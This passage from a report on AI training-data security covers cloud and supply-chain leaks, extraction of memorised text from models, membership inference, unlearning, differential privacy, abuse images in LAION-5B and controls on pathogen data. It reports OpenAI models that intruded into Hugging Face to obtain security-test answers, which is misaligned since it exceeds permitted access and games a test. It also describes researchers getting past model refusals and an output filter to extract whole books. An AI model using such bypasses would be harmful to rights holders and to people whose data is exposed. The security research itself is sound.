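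Microsoft (2023) said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It described the exposed information as backups from two former employees' computers and their messages with colleagues. In its statement, Microsoft did not mention the passwords Wiz found, so it is unclear whether they still worked. Microsoft also did not say there whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link in almost three years.

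Microsoft also said that Azure's link feature had no security flaw, while Wiz considers this type of link unsafe for sharing files with outsiders. An employee made the mistake, but Azure let that employee create a link valid for 30 years and kept no record of it.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model was attracting worldwide attention. Within minutes it found a database that anyone on the internet could open and take full control of without a password. Wiz reported that the database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text.

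Wiz listed the database's tables but ran no queries more intrusive than that. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The discovery shows that outsiders could have read or changed the data, but not that any criminal did so.

### The theft from Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it holds the experts' personal records and may hold confidential material from its customers. Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys from computers that installed it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro,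 2026, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*).

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. How much the intruder took is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of a complaint against Mercor, lists a similar amount:

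- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs and Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

The complaint took these figures from public reports, which may simply repeat the hackers' claims.

In a June statement, Mercor (2026) gave no total but said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a lawsuit over the data of more than 40,000 people. That would be less than 1% of the experts, so both could be accurate.

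Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor said the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers use their own platforms. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to the security news site teiss, and Dina (2026) later reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. That loss is hard to reconcile with Mercor's June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

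### Later breaches in 2026

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI datasets and models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explained that the intruder was a set of OpenAI models looking for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), said that the only customer content the models had accessed was solutions to such tests, stored in five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public datasets or models on the site, which could have spread the damage to anyone who downloaded them.

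Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to other businesses, had two breaches in October. Criminals stole billing information and access keys in the first breach. In the second, they attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and gained access to datasets.

LiteLLM suffered another attack that month, this time because of a key left in public. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), the company traced the attack to a master key that it had accidentally published on GitHub in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the company had noticed the mistake and removed the file but had not cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to release a version of LiteLLM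 that stole credentials. It was available for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen logins within four and a half hours of the release.

The table separates what outsiders could reach in the main incidents from what someone has confirmed that they took or read.

| Incident | Within outsiders' reach | Confirmed taken or read |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, December 2024 snapshot | 11,908 working keys and passwords | No confirmed misuse |
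| Microsoft, 2020 to 2023 | 38 terabytes of private data, with power to change or delete it | Only what Wiz examined |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, with full control of the database | Only what Wiz examined |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Some internal systems | Experts' personal data; total amount disputed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Test solutions in five datasets; credentials |
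| Fireworks, October 2026 | Internal and billing data, keys and datasets | Billing information, keys and AI-related data |

### Which measures would have helped

Secret scanning means searching files for strings that look like keys, ideally before publication. It could have prevented the exposures in Common Crawl, since Truffle found those keys with a scanner that website developers can also use. It did not protect Microsoft, whose own scanner had detected the link on GitHub, because the company wrongly dismissed the alert as a false positive. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of that error and extended GitHub's scanning to links with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates.

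LiteLLM's mistake shows why the owner of an exposed key must cancel it. Deleting the original leaves earlier copies in place, as with the pictures in CommonPool, but no copy of the key works once it has been cancelled.

A link that only let people read the model files would have prevented the Microsoft leak and protected the models, even with an expiry date in 2051. Microsoft recommends that such links last an hour or less, but a download link on a public page has to work for months. Short lifetimes are more useful for keys that software can renew automatically. They might have shortened the Mercor intruder's week of access, although an intruder who is already inside may be able to steal newer keys.

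Wiz recommends keeping files shared with outsiders in a separate storage account. This would have kept Microsoft's backups private even if an employee had still created a link with full control. Outsiders could still have tampered with the public models, however, unless the link was read-only.

DeepSeek needed to take the more basic step of requiring a password for the database or blocking outside connections to it. It could have found the problem with the same quick check of its public systems that Wiz ran. Keeping chats and keys out of the logs would also have left less for an intruder to read.

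Encryption helps only if the intruder cannot get the decryption key. Cloud services commonly encrypt stored files, but they decrypt them for anyone with valid access, including a stranger with an over-broad link. Microsoft's backups would have been safer if the employees had encrypted them before uploading and kept the key elsewhere. The lawsuit against Mercor alleges that it failed to encrypt sensitive data. Mercor denies the allegations. Encryption might not have helped if the stolen credentials also gave access to the decrypted files.

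Access logs can trigger an alarm, and investigators can later use them to see what an intruder opened, but they rarely stop a theft by themselves. With complete logs, Microsoft could have found out whether anyone else had used its link.

Supplier checks would have protected Mercor most directly. A company can wait until new versions of outside software have been available for a few days before installing them, which gives other people time to discover hidden code. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM release in October. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to approve exceptions. Mercor says it has now audited all the outside software it uses and regularly replaces its keys.

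Such checks are harder when suppliers have suppliers of their own. The workplace software company Notion said the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers, and one of those breaches came through Fireworks' cloud provider. Even if Notion had vetted Fireworks carefully, it would have had no direct control over that provider's security.

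## Recovering training data from finished models

A company can keep its training data on a password-protected server and still expose some of it through the model it releases. Suppose the apple grower's website once listed her home phone number, and a crawler copied the page before she deleted it. A model trained on that copy may reproduce the number when questioned by someone who never saw the page and has no access to the server. Similarly, an assistant trained on a company's payroll emails could reveal their contents to any employee who uses it.

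### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation means a model has stored a training passage closely enough to reproduce it, and extraction means getting the model to output that passage. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract, as Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. In membership inference, an attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training set learns that he has HIV.

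Models do not store passages the way databases store files. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that a model's internal numbers hold statistical relationships learned from the training data. The model uses them to give each possible next token a probability. The chance that it writes a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in it:

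*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₗ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, *p*₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on for all *l* tokens. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, it will write the whole passage 61% of the time. At 50% per token, the chance is about one in a quadrillion.

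Repetition raises these probabilities because each copy of a passage adjusts the model towards the same words. Common Crawl had archived at least 17 copies of the RT article that Llama reproduced. Distinctive passages are also at risk, because a model can often predict the end of an ordinary sentence from general patterns of English but can reliably complete a random phone number only by storing it. An unusual opening also tends to have one continuation in the training data, while a common phrase has thousands. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that the records easiest to recognise as training data tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words.

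### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorised individual training examples, some containing personal information. Early attacks of this kind recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages, including rare and sensitive ones, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Chatbots usually reply to a passage instead of continuing it, so the standard extraction test rarely works on them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way to make ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and output training data at 150 times its normal rate. Post-training had made ChatGPT's memorised text harder to reach but had not removed it. They also recovered gigabytes of training data from other models.

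### Whole books from commercial models

The longest exact passage that Nasr's team got from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters. Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of several books from a commercial model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes their attempts to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short piece from the start of each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

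| Model | Attempts needed to get past safeguards | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of recovering the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less. None of the models could continue the control, a novel published after the developers had finished collecting their training data.

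These figures are not a ranking of the providers, because each comes from a single run with settings the researchers chose separately for each model. The safeguards did differ, since Gemini and Grok continued the book on request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused. GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers could extract other passages by starting from later chapters, so the refusal did not mark the limit of what it had memorised.

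Newer models have since overtaken all four, but they also memorise training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, after finding that leading models could reproduce its reference solutions almost word for word.

Results for one famous book are a poor guide to others. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a range of downloadable models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied enormously, with some books memorised in full. An average over random training text does not reveal such cases.

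### How long a match must be

Estimates of memorisation depend heavily on what researchers count as a match. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers had each model write 100 versions of every excerpt, so they searched for short matches in about 100 times as much text as the book contains. They also gave the models detailed plot summaries, which could reveal some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the paper also found copied passages of several hundred words, and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

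*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading short matches can be. It tested the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones for 10 tokens, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been good guessing. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one new passage counted in the second figure overlapped with the training data.

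The team also found that a model can memorise far more than an attacker could extract. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably recover only 12.3% of the book word for word.

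Some passages that passed the team's test for memorisation had a probability of only around 10⁻²¹ of being generated in a single attempt. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one of these, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. The lower figure is therefore the better measure of what an attacker could get today, although a better attack could raise it.

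### Email addresses and phone numbers

The extraction of popular novels probably makes the danger to private records look greater than it is, because people copy and quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, whereas a medical letter may appear there once. Researchers call a passage "*k*-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples (*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, 2025). Privacy depends most on cases where *k* is 1 or close to it.

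Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether Pythia models could reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the Pile when given up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It got 19.6% of the email addresses and 14.2% of the IP addresses right, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of all items.

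An attacker who has the 80 tokens before an address often has the document already, so this test overstates the practical danger. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, also doubt that such tests measure memorisation. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers across 32 languages. Most successes came when the prompt contained strong hints, such as a name that also formed the email address, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. Without such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

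Some of Pythia's correct email addresses were therefore probably guesses too. Its correct IP addresses are harder to explain as guesses, because a person's name gives no clue to them, although a similar address nearby might. The two teams also used models with different training data, and neither reported how success varied with the number of times an item appeared in that data. Their results therefore don't show how often a model reveals a detail that appeared only once in its training data.

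Luo's team also asked for contact details without naming anyone. Fewer than 0.3% of the email addresses and phone numbers that the largest model produced were real (140 addresses and 2,074 phone numbers). The researchers consider this negligible, partly because the output often included generic addresses such as a company's "info@" account. An attacker would also struggle to tell the real numbers from the invented ones. However, anyone whose private number is among the 2,074 has still had it exposed.

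Models reveal more of their training data when it repeats the same details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that, across 5,000 queries, the open model GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. These internal emails from a bankrupt energy company constantly repeat employees' addresses.

A single test before release can also miss a leak that develops later. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that further training can make a model reveal an email address from earlier training data that it had not revealed before. This happened mostly when the new text shared wording with that data. A company that keeps updating its model would have to repeat the test after each round of training.

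### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The simplest membership tests check whether a model gives a record an unusually high probability. They often fail because a model also gives high probabilities to predictable text outside its training data. In stronger tests, the attacker trains some reference models with the record and others without it, then checks which group the real model resembles more closely.

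Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to one billion parameters each, to evaluate the strong tests. They measured success as the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training record above a record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Weak tests often do no better. The strong test stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. For one model, ten passes raised the score from 0.573 to 0.797, further evidence that repetition increases the risk.

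Luo's team tried eight tests on passages with email addresses, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.6. Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared older training text with newer text from outside the training set, so a test could score well by detecting the age of the text rather than memorisation.

A test that performs weakly on average can still identify some records more reliably. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes's strong test flagged most confidently in one model, 713 had been in the training data, compared with the 500 expected by chance. The researchers still could not realistically extract the text of any of these records, because even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

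Few attackers could afford to train 128 reference models for each test, as Hayes's team did, especially if the target were a large commercial model. The tests' errors also limit their use in court. In a 2026 lecture reported in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said the tests can provide evidence, but not definitive proof, that a book was in the training data.

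### Deduplication and filters

Removing duplicates from training data reduces the repetition that leads to memorisation. The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates, but then reintroduced some repetition by including the highest-scoring pages several times. Deduplication removes similar documents or passages, so it can also miss a phone number that appears on many otherwise different pages.

Developers can mask personal details before training. Subramani's team built a detector that flagged 1.28 million strings in the Pile as US or Canadian phone numbers without a country code, but estimated from a manual check that only about 278,000 were real. False alarms matter less here than in many filters, because masking a part number by mistake does most models little harm. Names and medical histories are harder to detect because they have no fixed format.

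An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. Google's filter sometimes stopped Gemini from reproducing a book, but Ahmed's team got around it by changing the settings and the request. Filters that look for exact copies can also miss slightly altered text. Output filters offer no protection once a developer publishes the model's files, because anyone can then run the model without them.

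### Unlearning

Retraining a model every time someone asks the developer to delete their data would be very expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to avoid this by adjusting the existing model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers.

Information that was meant to be removed from a model often remains in it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which further training restored more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. According to *PrivUn* (2026), an attacker may need only a few of the original examples, and can sometimes recover the information just by putting them in the prompt. Common benchmarks miss this because they only check the model's outputs when nobody is trying to restore the information.

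In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts had recovered facts that models were meant to have unlearned. They succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, though the typical rate was lower. Unlearning may still prevent accidental leaks from an online chatbot, but it is weak protection for a model that attackers can download and retrain.

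### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, so it protects against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A training process has this property if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

- *M* is the training process, which includes some randomness.
- *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ by one record.
- *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give out the apple grower's phone number.
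- *ε* (epsilon) sets how much the record can change the probability of such a result. Smaller values give more privacy.
- *δ* (delta) is a small extra probability that the guarantee allows.

The rule must hold for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every set of results.

Suppose *D* contains the grower's record, *D*′ does not, and *ε* is 1. Suppose also that training without her record has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that outputs her number, perhaps by coincidence. Training with her record can raise that chance to at most e × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, plus *δ*. The rule also limits membership inference. If *δ* is negligible, an attacker who was 50% sure that her record was in the data can become at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%, sure.

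This calculation holds only if her number appears in just one record. If it appears in three, the limit on the increase rises from a factor of e (about 2.7) to a factor of e³ (about 20).

Training software can limit how much each example changes the model's internal numbers, then add random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise obscures most details that come from a single example but preserves patterns that many examples share. This also makes it harder for the model to learn rare facts that developers want it to know.

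### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters that Google trained using this method. The model was the largest downloadable language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its *ε* is at most 2 and its *δ* at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With these values, the 0.1% chance in the grower's case could rise to about 0.74%, and the attacker could become 88% sure.

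The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, rather than a person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences has less protection. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a sequence that appeared seven times, the limit would be e¹⁴, a 1.2-million-fold increase, which is too high to offer any practical guarantee.

The risk is probably much lower than this worst case. Google prompted VaultGemma with excerpts from about a million training samples, and the model never reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly or nearly exactly. The same test found memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

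VaultGemma performs worse as a result. The table compares its scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and OpenAI's much older GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
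| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. But private training would be expected to cause a large loss on TriviaQA, since many trivia answers appear in few documents. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

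A developer can also start with an ordinary pretrained model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Google warns that this leaves the pretraining data exposed. It could still suit a hospital whose confidential records are used only in fine-tuning, especially if the hospital applied the privacy guarantee to each patient's whole file instead of to separate passages.

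## Open data that enables harm: abuse images in LAION-5B and pathogen data

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave a lethal pathogen's genome and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon as examples of data hazards, meaning data that creates risk if it spreads. UNESCO quotes him in its guidelines and advises governments to keep data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Bostrom was writing about true information, so his concept does not cover a fake disease like bixonimania.

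Hazardous data can do harm by itself or through a model trained on it. A picture of child abuse harms the victim again each time someone views it, whether or not AI is involved. A virus's genome is useless to most people who download it, but a model trained on many genomes might help someone cause harm even if they could not interpret the genomes themselves.

### Links to abuse images in LAION-5B

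LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion captioned image links that LAION built from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse.

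The researchers did not view the images. Their software compared the images' perceptual hashes with those that child-protection organisations keep for known abuse images. The team also used cryptographic hashes and classifiers, and found new candidates that outside organisations later verified. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported its matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

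404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed image in 5.8 million entries, so a reviewer who checked a million random entries would have had a 16% chance of finding one.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M the day before Thiel's report came out. In its notice, LAION (2023) said it had filtered both lists for illegal content before releasing them. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that abuse images might get into their datasets.

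LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although the Stanford team had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the maintainer first, as Carlini's team did, so that publicity does not help people exploit the problem. LAION's complaint is fair, because the news also reached people who would want the images. But the Stanford team had reported the links to child-protection organisations, which can get the images removed from the websites hosting them.

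### The cleaned list

Before releasing Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, LAION compared the image hashes it already held with more than 16 million hashes of suspected abuse images, nearly all from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. Nobody at LAION therefore had to open a suspicious link. LAION found and removed 2,236 matching links, which it says include the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

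LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. The limit applies only to exact copies of images that LAION's partners already knew about, so it excludes resized copies and images that no organisation has catalogued.

LAION's own figures suggest that it missed some abuse images. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, presumably from his search of the same dataset, and LAION could match only 1,714 of them. Some of the others may have been false alarms or files that websites had changed, so the true total is unknown.

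LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its software had flagged as suspicious. People who hold an old copy can delete everything missing from the new list, and LAION says the extra removals keep this comparison from revealing which few links were illegal. LAION removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported, too, because the pictures might expose private information about children. Users must now state their affiliation before downloading the list.

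LAION concluded that even the best filters cannot reliably keep abuse images out of a web-scale dataset. It advises other developers to obtain hash lists from child-protection organisations. These lists would catch known images, but developers would still need classifiers to find new ones.

### Old copies and trained models

LAION urged everyone with the original dataset to delete or clean it, but could not force them to. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

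Cleaning the list also did not change existing models. Thiel called on companies to stop distributing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. In August 2024 the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. People who had already downloaded that version could keep using it.

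It is unclear how much the illegal pictures contributed to what these models can do. Fortune (2023) reported that, before Thiel's study, researchers thought image generators produced abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Thiel thinks the illegal pictures probably had some influence too, though not necessarily a large one. He also warned that repeated copies of a picture are a problem, particularly because they reinforce the images of specific victims. This fits the evidence that repetition makes models memorise text.

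Removing the known abuse images therefore protects the children in them, but it does not stop a model from generating new images of abuse. Some people have proposed removing every picture of a child from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this idea using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images. The detection software could not find every child in the dataset, and people needed only a few more attempts to get a picture of a child wearing glasses from the filtered model than from an unfiltered one. Further training on pictures of children made this difference smaller.

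Such filtering would also make a model worse at drawing families or schools. LAION offers a version of its list that leaves out most sexual images instead, which removes about 3% of the original entries. This affects most users less, although a determined person could again use further training to put the missing material back.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts depend on how hard analysts look, and they do not show which models or datasets were involved.

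### Other training sets

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that nearly 680 of the pictures showed known or suspected abuse or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims the authorities had identified or already knew about.

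That is about one picture in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because NudeNet's makers collected sexual images on purpose and the centre counted a wider range of material. The collection had been online since 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Many of the researchers needed only the classifier, so they may never have looked at the pictures it was trained on.

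Companies' private training data also contains suspected abuse images, but outsiders learn less about them. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, and most came from Amazon. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon scanned data it was gathering to train models, including pages from the public web, and removed the flagged files before training.

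Companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's reporting form for very different reasons, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, and this led many people to assume wrongly that the reports showed a large number of AI-generated images. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, and the company says none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

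Amazon also said that it had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which produced a high rate of false alarms. The number of reports therefore does not show how much illegal material the data contained. NCMEC could not investigate the reports because Amazon said it had no details about where the files came from. LAION's list, by contrast, gives an address for every picture, so the Stanford team could report where each one was.

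Thiel could find the illegal images because LAION-5B was open, but other people had also been able to download them since 2022. A company that scans its data before training avoids spreading such images, and it would help investigators much more if it also recorded each file's source.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Some AI models for biology work much like language models but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that such tools will continue to need large biological datasets. Most of this data poses no special danger, but a model that learned how viruses spread or evade immunity might help someone create a more dangerous virus.

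Some developers have chosen to leave virus data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. Evo 2 then performed poorly at predictions about viruses that infect humans (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*). ESM3, a model of proteins, also did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left out viral proteins.

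But people can download Evo 2 and train it further, and many viral genomes are public. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and at recognising coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

The exclusion was therefore at least partly reversible. The researchers compared the retrained model with the original Evo 2, so the result does not show whether it became as good as a model trained on these viruses from the start. Better predictions also do not prove that a model could design a dangerous virus. But leaving out data gives little protection if other people can easily put it back.

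Another limit of leaving documents out of a language model's training data is that an agent can retrieve them later by searching the web. Making the documents themselves hard to obtain would also prevent this.

### Five levels of access to pathogen data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed restricting a small part of new biological data according to what an AI model could learn from it. The table summarises the five Biosecurity Data Levels from the companion paper on dual-use pathogen data.

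| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download records and limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Checks on each user's identity |
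| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans behave, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) states that more than 100 researchers endorsed this framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that more than 100 researchers at a biotechnology conference endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

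In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data. The code runs on isolated computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. The method is less certain to work for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. A trained model can also reveal what it learned, so the proposal would not let researchers take models trained on the most hazardous data out of the environment.

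The proposal also includes decoys, counterfeit records that look real but contain subtle biological errors. If someone opens one, the data holder gets a warning of possible misuse. The decoys' designers would have to keep honest researchers from using them by mistake, since a decoy would corrupt a study's results.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They object to leaving this to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it funds much of the research it would judge. They add that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and that scientists can rarely appeal. The new board would have fixed deadlines and an appeals process, and its rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

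### How well the evidence supports the levels

The proposed rules would apply only to new data, so some of the existing risk would remain. A government cannot recall viral genomes that thousands of people have already downloaded, and the Evo 2 experiment shows that such sequences can improve a model's performance on human viruses.

The strictest controls apply to functional data, which links changes in a virus to their effects. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that this data matters most, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in the body. The experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 do not test this assumption, because they left out or added sequences rather than functional data. The researchers acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses thrive from sequences alone. If later models can also do this for the most dangerous traits, restricting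 functional data will achieve much less.

Researchers could test the assumption by training matching models with and without functional data, preferably on harmless viruses. But data published while they wait for the results will stay public. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that worst cases are worth preventing even if nobody knows when they might happen. This is a good reason to restrict a small amount of new data early, but a weaker reason to extend the restrictions to data with clearer benefits.

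Controls on data could also make it safer to release models openly. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability is hard to get, developers have less reason to keep the model secret. Many more researchers might gain from an open model than would lose access to the restricted data.

### The case for open biological data

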